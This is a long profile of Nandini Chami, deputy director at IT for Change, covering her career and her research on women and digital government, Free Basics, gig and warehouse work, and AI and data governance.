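# Nandini Chami: career, research and policy work at IT for Change

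## Who is Nandini Chami, and how did she reach her post at IT for Change?

Nandini Chami is a researcher and policy advocate in Bengaluru, India, who works on how digital technology affects women's rights and economic development. She is deputy director and fellow in research and policy engagement at IT for Change, a non-profit organisation that does research, advocacy and field projects on digital technology and social justice. She is known mainly for her writing with Anita Gurumurthy, the organisation's executive director. The two have published together since at least 2012, at first on gender and the internet and later on digital trade, data and artificial intelligence.

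Almost everything on record about her career comes from IT for Change itself, in staff pages, annual reports and a two-page CV from 2018. These sources agree on her degree and duties. Several dates are missing, including the year she joined, and can only be given as ranges.

### IT for Change

According to IT for Change, its founders set it up in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under the law of Karnataka, a southern Indian state. Its current staff page, *ITfC Team*, lists Gurumurthy as a founding member and Gurumurthy Kasinathan, who leads the education work, as a co-founder. The organisation seems to have started serious activity a few years later, as its directors wrote of "just about five years of active existence" in the *Annual Report 2008-2009*.

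IT for Change also obtained special consultative status that year with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which coordinates the UN's economic and social work. The status allows a non-governmental organisation to send representatives to certain UN meetings and submit written statements, but it does not mean that the UN endorses the organisation's views. It is useful in Chami's job because a good part of her advocacy takes place at the UN.

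The directors decided early on to combine research, advocacy and field projects while keeping the staff small. The education team works with government schools, mostly helping teachers make and share their own digital materials with free software. By 2016 its Subject Teacher Forum had a network of more than 20,000 teachers across Karnataka, according to IT for Change's *Annual Report 2015-16*, and the education departments of two other states, Telangana and Assam, had begun similar programmes. The field team is based in Mysuru (formerly Mysore), south-west of Bengaluru. Chami belongs to the research and policy side but has contributed to the Mysuru work for most of her time at IT for Change.

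Much of IT for Change's money has come from abroad, and Chami joined shortly after a funding shortage. In 2008-09 two of the organisation's three main funders could not renew their support, and spending fell from about 13.4 million rupees that year to 10.6 million the next. The recovery was largely due to the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that pays for research in developing countries. It provided 12.9 million (69 per cent) of the 18.6 million rupees in project funds that IT for Change received in 2009-10. The accounts in IT for Change's *Annual Report 2009-2010* also show smaller sums from the Dutch organisations Hivos and Edukans, UNICEF, the European Union and an Indian institute for e-government, while older grants from the Ford Foundation and the UN Development Programme still paid for some of the work.

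Most of the IDRC money, 10.2 million rupees, was for a new research programme on gender and citizenship in Asia. Chami later co-wrote the summary of its findings, and IDRC went on to fund two more of the projects on her CV.

### Education and career

Chami took her master's degree in Urban and Rural Community Development at the Tata Institute of Social Sciences in Mumbai, which began as a school of social work. Community development is the branch of social work that deals with whole villages or neighbourhoods instead of individual clients. It trains people to find out what a place lacks, help residents form associations, and deal with the officials who control services and welfare payments. IT for Change's field staff do similar work in Mysuru, using phones and video as well. IT for Change's *Nandini Chami Curriculum Vitae* (2018) does not give the year of the degree or list any job before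 she joined the organisation.

The CV doesn't give a joining date either. She is not on the staff lists in the annual reports for 2008-09 and 2009-10, the second of which covers the year to March 2010. The first trace of her is a blog post on her author page, IT for Change's *Nandini Chami*, written a week after she visited Gangavati, in the Koppal district of Karnataka. She went there for a study of how to design village knowledge centres, which IT for Change was doing for an advisory body called the Karnataka Knowledge Commission. The study ran from January to August 2011, according to IT for Change's *Exploring an institutional model for Community Knowledge Centres*. She therefore probably joined between the spring of 2010 and August 2011, assuming that the staff list was complete and that she went to Gangavati as an employee, not a temporary researcher.

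The record is firmer from 2012. In April of that year, *Key findings from the CITIGEN Programme* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2012) brought together five research projects and six essays from the gender and citizenship programme. Both signed it for IT for Change, and it is the earliest known dated text with both their names. In the same month, Chami attended a meeting in Bengaluru on whether seven Karnataka agencies and departments were publishing the information that India's Right to Information Act requires them to disclose without being asked. She wrote it up in IT for Change's *Civic agencies need to deal proactively with RTI*. In July, Gurumurthy and Chami (2012) reported on the organisation's first Mysuru project. The credits list her as "Nandini. C", a form that recurs in the field centre's documents. Her CV also lists her on the core team of Women-gov, a research project in India, Brazil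 and South Africa, from 2012 to 2014.

Her next documented title is senior research associate, according to her undated author profile at Internet Policy Review. She "leads the work on community informatics and development", according to the same profile. A reasonable guess for its date is 2016, when the journal published an article by Gurumurthy and Chami.

Community informatics is the study and design of information technology to serve a local community. A typical project is a village centre, controlled by a local group, where residents use shared computers and phones to find out about public services. A company selling phones in the same village would start from individual customers and what they can pay. IT for Change's directors saw the field as a way for people far from the centres of power to take some control of the technology. In 2010 they argued that it needed public money because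 donors were losing interest.

Chami became deputy director between November 2016 and the end of 2018. An old IT for Change staff page, *Bengaluru Team*, lists her as a senior research associate. The page dates from November 2016 or later, because a colleague's entry mentions a post held since that month. Her 2018 CV lists her as deputy director. In IT for Change's *Our Team* (2021), the staff list for 2020-21, she is the only deputy director and appears directly after the two executive directors and the director.

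The word "fellow" is missing from that list, so it seems to be a later addition. It may not reflect a change in her own standing, because Gurumurthy's title also grew, from executive director to "Executive Director and Senior Fellow". This looks more like a change of style across the organisation than a second promotion. An author page on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, lists Chami as independent and in the United States, but IT for Change's own staff page lists her as deputy director and fellow, so the SSRN entry is not good evidence that she changed jobs.

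### What the post involves

According to her staff biography, Chami does research and advocacy on digital rights and the political economy of women's rights, or how ownership, markets and state power shape what women gain or lose as society goes digital. The biography lists two advocacy themes, both connected with the UN's 2030 Agenda, the development goals that governments adopted in 2015. They are "data for development", the use of data to plan and measure progress in poorer countries, and gender justice in digital technology.

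According to her 2018 CV, Chami was then co-leading a project on gender equality in the digital economy with Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era, a feminist network in the Global South. She was also a co-investigator on a study of how several countries govern platform companies, and part of the team working on digital trade. In 2017 and 2018 she taught on The Gendered Digital, a short course that IT for Change ran with Azim Premji University in Bengaluru.

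Chami's staff biography has barely changed since she was a senior research associate, so it is a poor guide to how the promotion changed her role. It mentions neither AI nor platform work. Outside organisations add little. The biography from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a network for worker-owned and user-owned digital platforms, closely follows IT for Change's wording. It is unclear whether she became responsible for staff or budgets as deputy director.

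The rest of Chami's job is "strategic support" to Prakriye, the field centre in Mysuru. She supports its training of women's rights groups in using digital tools and its classes for adolescent girls in the surrounding villages. Gurumurthy directs the centre's work, and a coordinator, Anupama Suresh, has handled its programmes, according to the staff entries in IT for Change's *Mysore Team*.

Prakriye grew out of a project with Mahila Samakhya Karnataka, a government programme that organises poor rural women into village collectives. When the project ended in 2008-09, IT for Change used what it had learned to set up a Centre for Community Informatics and Development in Mysuru, which it also called Prakriye (IT for Change, 2013). The core of the work is seven information centres in two rural blocks, Hunsur and H.D. Kote, which go back to 2005. Each serves four or five villages. A young local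 woman trained by the Prakriye team runs the centre day to day. She tells people which welfare schemes they qualify for, helps them apply, and records voice messages that an automated phone system sends out.

According to figures IT for Change published for 2015-16, the seven centres helped with 459 applications for benefits, a little more than one a week at each centre, and sent 80 voice messages to a group of 600 people. Prakriye also started a monthly video newsletter, *Nodu Sakhi* ("Watch, my friend"), with short films on gender and local government. Its staff and the centre workers showed nine episodes to 3,355 people at 178 village screenings, and used them to start discussions among the women's collectives. The figures do not show how many applications ended in a payment, which would be the better test of the centres.

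The work with girls began before Chami joined the organisation. In 2009-10, the Mysuru team used money from UNICEF to teach girls who had dropped out of school to take photographs and make videos about their villages. On one outing, the shop that some of the girls had planned to photograph was closed, and a barber invited them to photograph his instead. According to IT for Change, it was the first time women had entered this all-male place, and they could do so because they were holding a camera. In March 2016, the South Asia Women's Fund gave Prakriye a grant for a new programme to build the confidence and leadership of adolescent girls. IT for Change calls this kind of teaching critical "education for empowerment". The girls learn to use the tools and to question customs such as early marriage.

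### Her argument about access

In March 2018 Chami was in New York for the annual session of the Commission on the Status of Women, which negotiates UN policy on gender equality, and talked about this work to UN Women, the UN's gender equality agency. In UN Women's *In the words of Nandini Chami* (2018), she accepted that access to information and communication technologies was "still a basic concern", given the gaps between women and men and between town and country, but she complained that the discussion tended to stop there. She wanted it to be about "meaningful accessibility", by which she meant connections that women can afford and that suit the place where they live, and the ability to use them in ways that widen women's choices in life.

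IT for Change staff had discussed the idea before. At a 2009 workshop in Malaysia, they distinguished "tech goodies", cheap or free devices and services that users have little control over, from "tech power", technology that users can shape to their own advantage. In 2012, Gurumurthy and Chami also argued that women need political education before they can use online space as citizens.

In the interview, Chami also discussed Mysuru. She said that female literacy in the villages is low, child marriage is common, and a phone is of limited use to a woman who cannot read a form or has never heard of the scheme it is for. Each information centre therefore has a trained local woman. The team used photo essays, audio stories and videos to teach girls aged 13 to 17 their rights and challenge ideas about what girls may do. Families often marry a daughter off as soon as she reaches the legal age of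 18, but some of the girls had persuaded their parents to let them go to college in the nearest town first. More girls were taking buses to other villages for lessons, and some had used local leaders' school visits to complain about poor sanitation and the lack of infrastructure in Dalit communities, which are at the bottom of the caste order.

This testimony comes from someone who helped develop the training. Chami didn't say how many girls went to college, and without a comparison with other villages, we can't tell how much of the change was due to Prakriye. Her account fits the organisation's report from eight years earlier that most girls in the video project could now negotiate a delay of up to two years in their marriages, but that was also the organisation's own account. The programme's reach is uncertain too. Chami spoke of women's collectives in 55 to 60 villages, but seven centres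 with four or five villages each would cover only about 30. The network may have grown after 2016, or she may have been counting every village where a collective took part.

She also regarded access to digital government as a basic right for women in these villages. They had long had no part in local government, and could be shut out again as its services moved online. She said debates about online abuse in India tended to get stuck on free speech, which she thought "a very unproductive way to frame the conversation". Trolling frightens women into silence, so a rule that protects the abuser's speech regardless of the harm reduces theirs. She wanted lawmakers and the police to recognise online misogyny as psychological violence, and pointed out that existing laws did not treat gender as a basis for hate speech.

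## What has she studied, and what did the studies find?

In her field research, Chami first studied women's collectives in the villages around Mysuru and later studied warehouse and app workers in Indian cities. In between, she mostly co-wrote studies of policy and law. Her samples are small, and nearly all her work is co-written, so a summary of each study should specify her role.

### Women-gov and e-government

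The Women-gov project tested whether poor women gain a stronger voice in local government when they have digital tools and someone to guide them. It ran from March 2012 to March 2014 in Mysuru, Rio de Janeiro and Cape Town, according to IT for Change's technical report, *Women-gov* (2013). The Brazilian partner, Instituto Nupef, worked with black women leaders who wanted recognition as political actors, and the University of the Western Cape ran the South African site, according to IT for Change's *Women-Gov* project page.

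Chami co-wrote the Indian report, *The long march to we-gov* (Gurumurthy and Chami, 2014), which divides women's political strength into three kinds of power. Informational power is the ability to get public information and supply it to others. Associational power comes from belonging to a collective that can act together. Communicative power is the ability to speak up in public and be heard by officials.

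This was action research, in which the team set up services and revised them while studying their effects. After visiting more than 18 villages, the team chose two, Hosahalli and Taverekere, for new information centres. In April 2013 it surveyed 50 women there, only three of whom had ever handled a computer. In mid-2014 the team reported going back to 47 of the 50, and it also surveyed 44 women in two villages with older centres.

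On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score in the new villages rose from 2.3 to 2.63 for informational power, from 1.73 to 2.07 for associational power and from 1.47 to 2.1 for communicative power. These are modest gains, and it is hard to know what caused them. The team had no comparison villages and interviewed only women at the centre of the project. The sample sizes are also hard to reconcile, since the first survey covered 13 women in Taverekere and the second covered 14, although three women had supposedly left the village in between. Gurumurthy and Chami called the survey a "dip-stick" to set beside their field notes.

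Women in Devanahalli, which had a long-running centre, scored 3.69 for informational power, compared with 2.64 in Hosahalli, but the two villages scored about the same on the other measures. Across all four villages, only nine of 91 women said they always took part in the Gram Sabha, the open village assembly. A centre may therefore help women find out about a scheme long before it helps them influence the council that runs it, though two villages are too few to establish this.

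Some of the tools failed for practical reasons. The team planned to link the collectives by text message, but most phones on the market could not display Kannada, the local language. It switched to recorded voice messages, but the feature to let women reply was still unfinished in September 2014. The team also mapped local schools so that the official management committees could check the government's data, but found that the committees had stopped working. Gurumurthy and Chami concluded that access alone is not enough, the point Chami later made to UN Women. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports their larger hope of building a "feminist democratic culture" with digital tools.

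They also criticised e-government, the delivery of public services and information by computer, because officials treated it as a technical exercise and mostly ignored what keeps women out of local politics. Chami took up the subject for the UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP). According to her 2018 CV from IT for Change, she co-led a policy toolkit on e-government and gender equality, wrote a regional study with Gurumurthy and wrote a 2016 analysis of the Indian institutions involved, one of her few papers without a co-author.

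### Free Basics and Digital India

Free Basics was a Facebook service that let people open selected websites on their phones without paying for data. Facebook launched it in India with the telecom company Reliance Communications in early 2015, under the name Internet.org. Opponents said it violated net neutrality, the principle that a network should treat all internet traffic alike. A campaign called Save the Internet helped send the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) more than a million emails by April.

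Facebook replied that net neutrality should not prevent the poorest people from getting online for the first time. It renamed the service that September and bought billboards, television spots and full-page newspaper advertisements. It also gave its users a ready-made message of support, which led to 1.35 million submissions to TRAI. TRAI complained that Facebook had reduced its consultation to a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated poll". In December 2015 TRAI told Reliance to suspend Free Basics, and on 8 February 2016 it banned telecom companies from charging different prices for different content, with exceptions for emergency services and closed networks.

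In *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2016) argued that this victory was narrower than it seemed. They analysed 23 submissions from the round in which each side answered the other. Sixteen opposed charging different prices for different content, and seven supported it. Eleven of the opponents wanted the state to guarantee access for people who could not pay, but Save the Internet, the leading voice against Free Basics, did not. Like Facebook, it expected the market to connect the poor, and it differed only in wanting companies to respect net neutrality.

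TRAI also reasoned from the consumer's point of view. It held that people cannot judge the internet until they have used it, so a newcomer who sees only a few chosen sites cannot make an informed choice. The ruling did not settle how people without money would get online. Three months later, TRAI asked for views on free-data schemes that internet companies could run without telecom firms. Gurumurthy and Chami saw this consultation as a retreat.

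The 23 submissions are a reasonable sample of the organised arguments, but they reveal little about what the senders of about 2.4 million responses believed. Facebook told TRAI that its data from more than 35 countries showed Free Basics bringing people online faster and encouraging them to use the wider internet. Gurumurthy and Chami quoted this claim without testing it, so the article doesn't settle whether Free Basics had these effects. They pointed instead to Facebook's inconsistency, since in 2014 it had signed a petition against such discrimination in the United States.

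Another 2016 paper, *The Free Basics (of Facebook) debate in India*, defended the service against its critics. It compared Free Basics with goods the Indian government gives free to selected groups of poor people, and found no discrimination against start-ups. The comparison is only partly apt, because the regulator was worried about a private company choosing what new users see, and free rations from the state do not raise that concern.

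Gurumurthy and Chami had already argued for public provision in the Women-gov report. They criticised a plan to run optical fibre to every village council, which became part of Digital India, the government's flagship technology programme. The plan relied on private companies to connect homes once the fibre arrived. They argued that there had been little demand for earlier state schemes outside certain social groups, because many people could not read and there was little online in Indian languages. They wanted free or subsidised access points with staff to help.

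They returned to the programme with S. Thomas in a 2016 article in the Journal of Information Policy, "Digital India: Whose India? Whose Agenda?" Gurumurthy and Chami (2018) then assessed its outcomes for women in *Digital India as if women matter*. According to the summary in IT for Change's *Digital India through a gender lens*, the name "Digital India" is conveniently loose, because officials use it for a programme and politicians use it for the nation's revival.

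### Violence against women online

The Free Basics article included a case that complicates the demand for an open internet. In 2015 the activist Sunitha Krishnan took rape videos circulating online, blurred the victims, and posted the footage on YouTube so that the public could identify the men. The same openness had let the men shame their victims. Gurumurthy and Chami saw a legal dilemma in making platforms liable for what users post. Such a law can protect women's privacy and dignity, but platforms that fear penalties may also remove unpopular opinions or side with powerful people.

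In 2017 and 2018, Chami was a core team member on a study of the problem in India and Bangladesh. She co-wrote the Indian discussion paper with Gurumurthy and Amrita Vasudevan. It covered how the law and public institutions responded to "technology-mediated violence", abuse that men commit or spread through phones and the internet. Chami called for legal change in her UN Women interview during the same period.

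### Platform work seen from the household

In *The Unbearable Lightness Of Being A Gig Worker*, Ganapathy, Chami and Agarwal (2025) asked how platforms, the companies that assign driving, delivery and home services through an app, profit from household care work. They started from the worker's home, while research on platform work usually concentrates on the app. They used a "reproductive lens" from social reproduction theory, a branch of Marxist feminism. "Reproduction" here means the cooking, childcare and other care that make a person fit to work each day and raise the next generation of workers. Employers depend on this labour, which women mostly do unpaid.

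Chami and Anuradha Ganapathy designed the framework, but the credits do not list Chami among the interviewers. Between March and May 2023, the team interviewed 19 workers (11 women and eight men) in Kochi, Kolkata, Mumbai and New Delhi. Seven delivered food, seven drove for ride-hailing apps, four did salon work and one did home repairs. The paper is dated January 2025, although IT for Change lists it under 2024.

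The lens helps explain the choices of a single mother in salon work, given the name Sapna in the paper. She wanted an office job but settled for beauty work with Urban Company, an app for home services. In the morning she gets her daughter ready, packs her lunch and takes her to school. Sapna's mother looks after the girl when school ends, while Sapna's father and brother work full time. Sapna therefore chose the part-time option, knowing the app would give her fewer jobs and less money. She plans to go full time when her daughter is older.

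Ganapathy and colleagues found that Sapna's household had rearranged itself so that Urban Company could have a beautician on call, even though the app alone would suggest that she chooses her hours. Her work depends on the grandmother's time in the afternoons, which the company doesn't pay for. Sapna also bears the risk of a bad rating. Feedback reaches her three days after a job without the customer's name, so she can't find out what went wrong.

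Grandmothers also look after the children of nurses and clerks, and conventional employers don't pay the grandmothers either. The paper is more convincing about the drawback of flexibility for workers, who have no guaranteed hours or income. Padma, a former nurse, said her hospital job had been much better, but she left it for food delivery because she could stop working when her children needed her. Her decision partly supports the companies' case that flexible work meets a real need, but it also shows how few choices she had. Sixteen of the 19 workers worked full time on the apps, and ten were their household's main earner.

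Men's households adapted too, but differently. Madhavan delivered food part time, while his wife had a better-paid full-time job and still cooked for everyone. The paper calls this arrangement a "gig household", in which the whole family adjusts to the app.

Ganapathy and colleagues also counted unpaid help among workers and customers as a gain for platforms. For example, drivers warn one another about frauds on WhatsApp, and couriers phone customers to correct addresses that are wrong in the app. They did not estimate what this help is worth in money. They interpreted these accounts as "value extraction", but a reader who rejects the Marxist theory behind that term could still accept the accounts.

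Other researchers have found similar pressures. In *Risky Business*, Ravi (2025) drew on the accounts of ten women in Indian ride-hailing and food delivery to argue that the companies' idea of flexibility exposes women to more sexist and sexual violence. In *A ‘working lives’ approach to platform work*, Islam, Galeano Alfonso and Lorena Pla (2025) also connected paid and household work, using interviews with women couriers in Buenos Aires. These findings make it less likely that the 19 people the Indian team studied were unusual, but none of these studies can show what share of workers live this way.

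### Algorithmic management

The next study, *There's no ghost in the machine!* (2025), examined algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate and discipline work. Sadhana Sanjay, Nandini Chami, Saloni Mishra and Madhulika T. asked workers how it operates on them. Chami was also one of five people who conceived the study, a joint project of IT for Change and the Centre for Labour Studies at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru.

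The team interviewed 26 workers and five union organisers, mostly between November 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen of the workers were at an Amazon warehouse in Manesar, near Delhi, and the rest were seven food couriers, five home-service workers and one ride-hailing driver. All six women workers were at Amazon, so the point that mothers lose income on Urban Company because they can't accept every job comes from a male union organiser.

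Amazon workers described a target of scanning 1,200 products an hour, or one every three seconds, while also loading them into a truck. A system called ADAPT tracked their speed and idle time. Under the old rules, three bad reports led to one ADAPT notice, and three notices led to dismissal and a ban from all Amazon warehouses. The workers said managers could now issue a notice straight away. The workers earned between 14,000 and 18,000 rupees a month.

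A 2024 survey of 1,838 Amazon warehouse workers in India gives some outside support to the complaint about targets. Four out of five called their targets difficult or very difficult. A union federation and an Amazon workers' association ran the survey, so it is not a neutral check, but it is much larger.

Urban Company introduced "auto-acceptance" in 2023. A worker who opts in receives jobs automatically and cannot decline them. The company says it did this so that workers would spend less time looking for jobs, and the organiser agreed that they may earn more. Workers said it was hard to leave the system during the day, and that they needed a doctor's note to cancel for illness without a penalty.

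Other claims are harder to check. Zomato couriers in Bengaluru believed that the app held back orders from people who were close to earning a bonus and gave those orders to couriers several kilometres away. In the earlier study, a food courier named Nancy made a similar claim, saying that the app would sometimes lock her out after 79 of the 80 orders she needed, until the deadline had passed. Another courier said that Swiggy, Zomato's main rival, tracked its workers on a map and broke up gatherings by sending them orders in opposite directions.

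Interviews are a good way to find such patterns, because people who use an app all day notice things its designers may not disclose. Similar accounts from different cities, about 18 months apart, are worth investigating. But both studies recruited participants partly through other workers or unions, and couriers in the same WhatsApp group may have got the idea from each other. A worker who just misses a bonus will also remember it better than one who gets it. Only the companies' records could show whether couriers near their target receive fewer orders, and even those might not explain why.

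Sanjay and colleagues went further than this evidence allows when they wrote that the apparent randomness is "deliberately designed" to keep workers anxious. They did not include replies from Amazon, Urban Company, Zomato or Swiggy. *Algorithms and the politics of production in the platform economy* covers developers as well as drivers. It reports that developers do try to influence drivers' behaviour, but also run experiments and fix faults. A strange decision could therefore be a tactic, a test or a bug.

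That research does support the main argument behind the title. There is no "ghost in the machine" because people choose the targets and penalties, and managers then present the result as the computer's decision. One Urban Company worker missed a job because the notification never arrived, and the company told him it couldn't help because he had not accepted the job.

Speaking to a person on the phone therefore helps only if that person can overrule the app. Workers in another Indian study, reported by New Kerala in June 2026, still wanted to speak to a person, and a researcher named Kumar said they did not want to take their complaints to a bot. He also described warehouse technology more favourably, saying that handheld devices help workers find their way around and that people can adapt when a machine breaks down. The Manesar interviews may reflect one strict employer more than warehouse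 work in general. Press coverage blurred such differences. Newsreel Asia's *Algorithms Now Decide Wages, Work, Punishment in India’s App Economy* (2025) reported that app companies offered no way to appeal, but the Amazon workers had described a complaints app, though they thought it rarely worked in their favour.

### Laws and public alternatives

IT for Change commented on Karnataka's draft law for gig workers in August 2024, according to its *Full List of Publications*, which names no individual author. The state passed the law in 2025, and Sanjay and colleagues found its rules on algorithms weak. It lets a worker request information about automated decisions, but they said it provides no body to hear a challenge and gives unions no right to the same information. They wanted companies to enter their systems in a public register and involve workers in designing them. They also proposed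 banning automatic dismissal from an app unless an independent human body reviews the decision.

Chami and F. Partenio wrote *Pathways to Gender Equality in the Platform Economy* (2025), a policy agenda for the thirtieth anniversary of the UN women's conference in Beijing. IT for Change's edition cites a 2022 paper on workers' data rights by Chami, Gurumurthy and a colleague, as well as research on basic labour rights for people without standard employment contracts.

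Both platform-work studies also favour publicly funded or cooperative apps, though their evidence on these is discouraging. Kerala's government ran a ride-hailing app, Kerala Savari, from August 2022 to October 2024. It charged 8 per cent, while private companies took 20 to 30 per cent, but drivers found the official fares uncompetitive and technical faults put off passengers. The government suspended the app and planned a relaunch. Ganapathy and colleagues saw these problems as early difficulties that more public money could solve.

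Sanjay and colleagues recommended no-commission apps such as Namma Yatri, which charges drivers a flat subscription. But the only driver they interviewed said Namma Yatri offered him fewer rides after he cancelled some, and gave him no chance to explain the cancellations.

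## What do she and Anita Gurumurthy argue about AI and data?

Chami and Gurumurthy argue that the main problem with AI is who owns it. A few companies hold most of the data and computing power, and fairer algorithms would not change that. They want governments and communities to control more of the data and share in the income from it. They have developed this position since 2019 in papers on AI governance, women and farming.

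### Whose ideas are these?

IT for Change's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) for Chami lists 18 key publications. She wrote 15 of them with Gurumurthy, 12 with no other co-author. Gurumurthy's name comes first on all 15, which is not alphabetical order and may reflect her seniority or a larger share of the writing. The three papers Chami wrote alone are about social media and activism, Indian e-government, and new kinds of data for measuring gender equality, and none is about AI.

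Chami and Gurumurthy have continued to work together. Five of the six articles by Gurumurthy on Bot Populi's *Anita Gurumurthy* page were written with Chami. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, a February 2026 email interview with the journalist Saumya Kalia for the Indian outlet BehanBox, they answered every question as "we".

It is therefore hard to know which ideas began with Chami, or where she would disagree with Gurumurthy. Their colleagues share the ideas too. The "myth of ungovernability", a phrase from the 2026 interview for the belief that AI is too new and complex for ordinary law, had already appeared in IT for Change's *Reframing AI governance through a political economy lens* (2023), which Gurumurthy wrote with Deepti Bharthur. Sanjay's slides *AI Governance* (May 2026) repeated the point that technical fixes leave dominant companies in place. Gurumurthy is the more public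 advocate of these views. According to IT for Change, she sits on the board of the campaign organisation ETC Group and on several international advisory bodies. It is safest to say that Chami helped to write the organisation's position and has put her name to it many times.

### Intelligence capital

Gurumurthy and Chami set out their position in "The Wicked Problem of AI Governance" (2019). The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term "wicked problem" in 1973 for social problems so complex that people cannot agree on what the problem is or when they have solved it. In AI governance, the difficulty is finding the right mix of law, ethics and technical rules.

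They reviewed four debates of the time, on human rights, work, the public sphere and weapons, and identified what each left out. On the public sphere, they feared that social media algorithms would turn everyday social life into a commodity and that few people took the threat seriously, as they later told Kalia. On work, they cited projections of job losses made three years before ChatGPT, which don't show how many jobs AI has replaced since.

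Their central claim is about "intelligence capital", the economic advantage that firms gain by processing large stores of data. Much of the debate on AI and rights was about bias, such as a hiring program that scores women lower. Engineers can correct this kind of bias, but the company still owns the data and the model and keeps the profits.

The paper's example is soil and climate data that companies use against small farmers. A company with readings from thousands of farms may know more about a farmer's likely harvest than the farmer does, and it can use that knowledge when it sets the price of seed or the terms of a loan. This can happen even if its model is unbiased. Collecting better data from the smallest farms would improve the company's predictions and strengthen its bargaining position.

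This is a good argument against treating bias as the whole problem, but a weaker reason to neglect bias, because a farmer who is denied a loan because of a faulty model is worse off whoever owns the model. Farmers can also gain from accurate forecasts if they get to see them, so a lot depends on the terms of access.

Gurumurthy and Chami proposed treating AI as a public commons, a resource that a society holds in common and governs by shared rules. They also argued that data and AI are "two sides of the innovation coin", so poorer countries would need a share of both.

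### Who should control data?

In *Governing the abstract object of data*, Gurumurthy and Chami (2021) proposed treating data as a "semi-commons", a resource with both private and shared uses. The textbook example is the medieval open field, where each family grew crops on its own strips and everyone's animals grazed the whole field after the harvest. Gurumurthy and Chami criticised the European Union for giving individuals something close to ownership of their personal data without addressing the economic unfairness. The money comes from combining the records of millions of people, since one person's records are worth very little.

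In their 2022 working paper *Governing the Resource of Data*, Gurumurthy and Chami added that platforms that lock up data also waste it, because nobody else can put it to public use. According to Cherian's summary in The Hindu, *Who should govern our data?*, the paper argues that data should not be the exclusive property of one person or company.

Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should control data collected from its people and territory. Gurumurthy and Chami (2022), in *Innovation to Tackle Gender Inequality*, asked the UN to recognise the "digital sovereignty of peoples and nations". But a people and its government may want different things, and critics of data sovereignty in India have focused on this difference.

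In *Data sovereignty, of whom?*, Kovacs and Ranganathan (2019) studied Indian policy papers and officials' statements to find out who would gain from the government's claims. They agreed that foreign technology companies behave in some ways like colonial powers, but added that Indian companies can exploit Indians too, and that a state which helps them is complicit. They traced the problem to calling data a resource, which suggests that it is lying around for someone to take, much as colonisers once described inhabited land as nobody's. They preferred to think of data as an extension of the body.

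They were criticizing the government, but their criticism also applies to Gurumurthy and Chami, who call data "a social resource". Which description is better probably depends on the data. Records of a woman's periods are about her own body, so it would be odd for a village to own them. Shared control makes more sense for soil moisture readings, which don't describe anyone's body.

The fear of surveillance is well founded in India. *AI governance in India*, a 2024 journal article, describes how officials came to regard citizens' data as a "sovereign resource" for building a domestic AI industry. The article also covers the 2019 data protection bill, which would have let the government acquire any non-personal data to plan policy or target services. The law parliament passed in 2023 exempts various kinds of government processing and lets the central government exempt more.

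In the 2019 paper, Gurumurthy and Chami responded to this fear by proposing to divide control of data among public bodies, so that no single body holds all of it. This would help if the bodies were independent of each other and of the ministers who want the data, but it would help much less under a law that lets the government exempt itself.

Restrictions on data can also raise costs for local firms, which may rely on foreign cloud services, customers and investors. The Indian government withdrew the 2019 bill, saying it would hurt innovation. Gurumurthy and Chami acknowledged to Kalia that Indian industry wants access to global data markets and foreign capital. They said this conflicted with the country's talk of sovereignty, but did not estimate what their own policy would cost these firms. IT for Change had conceded part of the problem in 2023, when Gurumurthy and Bharthur wrote that rules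 designed for the most capable models can put small companies out of business and strengthen the largest ones.

It is also doubtful how much a country can achieve by holding on to its data. In *AI Governance from the South*, their write-up of a roundtable that Chami helped design, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) conclude that the infrastructure behind AI is now too large for most governments to match. A country could keep all its data at home and still have to rent foreign computers to use it.

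### Why not just add women?

Gurumurthy and Chami wrote their 2022 paper for a UN expert meeting on innovation and gender equality, ahead of the 67th session of the Commission on the Status of Women. They cited figures that show why people often propose bringing more women into technology. Women made up 22 per cent of AI workers worldwide, and start-ups led by women received 2.3 per cent of venture capital in 2020. They also repeated a forecast, published by UN Women in 2020, that between 40 and 160 million women would lose their jobs to technology by 2030. That range is too wide to establish much more than that the number could be large.

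They wanted more women in these jobs and proposed hiring quotas enforced by the state, but they objected to leaving "the political task of guaranteeing equality" to the market. Companies invest where they expect a return, so phone companies neglect places with few paying customers, and social media companies spend too little on moderating sexist abuse in languages with small markets. Some businesses also profit from women's weak position. Gurumurthy and Chami cited period-tracking apps that reuse intimate data for advertising, and AI start-ups that pay women in the Global South poorly to label data. A more diverse staff might notice such problems sooner, but would still be working for investors who expect a return.

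Their alternative is "public digital innovation", meaning new solutions that serve a public purpose and need public means, such as state money or law. The state would pay for internet connections and common technical standards, such as those for payments and data exchange. It would also fund data sets, platforms and AI tools in fields that matter for women's welfare. Local agencies, small firms and cooperatives could then build services on top of these without a large platform's permission.

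The law would set the terms on which companies may take part. Gurumurthy and Chami asked who would control an AI system that a company trained on women's reproductive health records, whether the local clinic would get the processed data, and whether patients could demand to know how accurate the system's diagnoses are. They wanted such rules because a powerful company could otherwise capture what the public had paid for. They mentioned British activists' worries about the role of Palantir, a US data company with ties to the security services, in managing National Health Service data.

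Gurumurthy and Chami argue more convincingly against the market than for the public alternative. They describe corporate failures in detail, but most of their examples of something better are young or small. These include Equal Care Coop, a British platform owned jointly by care workers and the people they look after, and India's SEWA Cooperative Federation, which was building online marketplaces for its members. The paper gives no results for either, and the troubles of Kerala's public ride-hailing app show that public ownership doesn't guarantee a service people want to use.

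Another of their examples is a digital birth register, linked to citizens' identity numbers, that the government and UNICEF were testing in parts of Uttar Pradesh. It was meant to show in real time where unusually few girls were being born, so that officials could act against sex-selective abortion. The aim is feminist, but such a register could also help officials watch particular families. Gurumurthy and Chami presented it as a way to improve public services and did not discuss this risk.

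### AgriStack

AgriStack is the Indian government's system for combining farm data. It gives each farmer a unique number linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme. According to Scroll.in, the agriculture ministry planned to start with the records of 115 million landholding farmers in an income-support programme and add data on crop insurance and soil. Others have objected to AgriStack on privacy grounds. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Digitisation of Agriculture in India* also warns that many farmers lack the digital skills to benefit.

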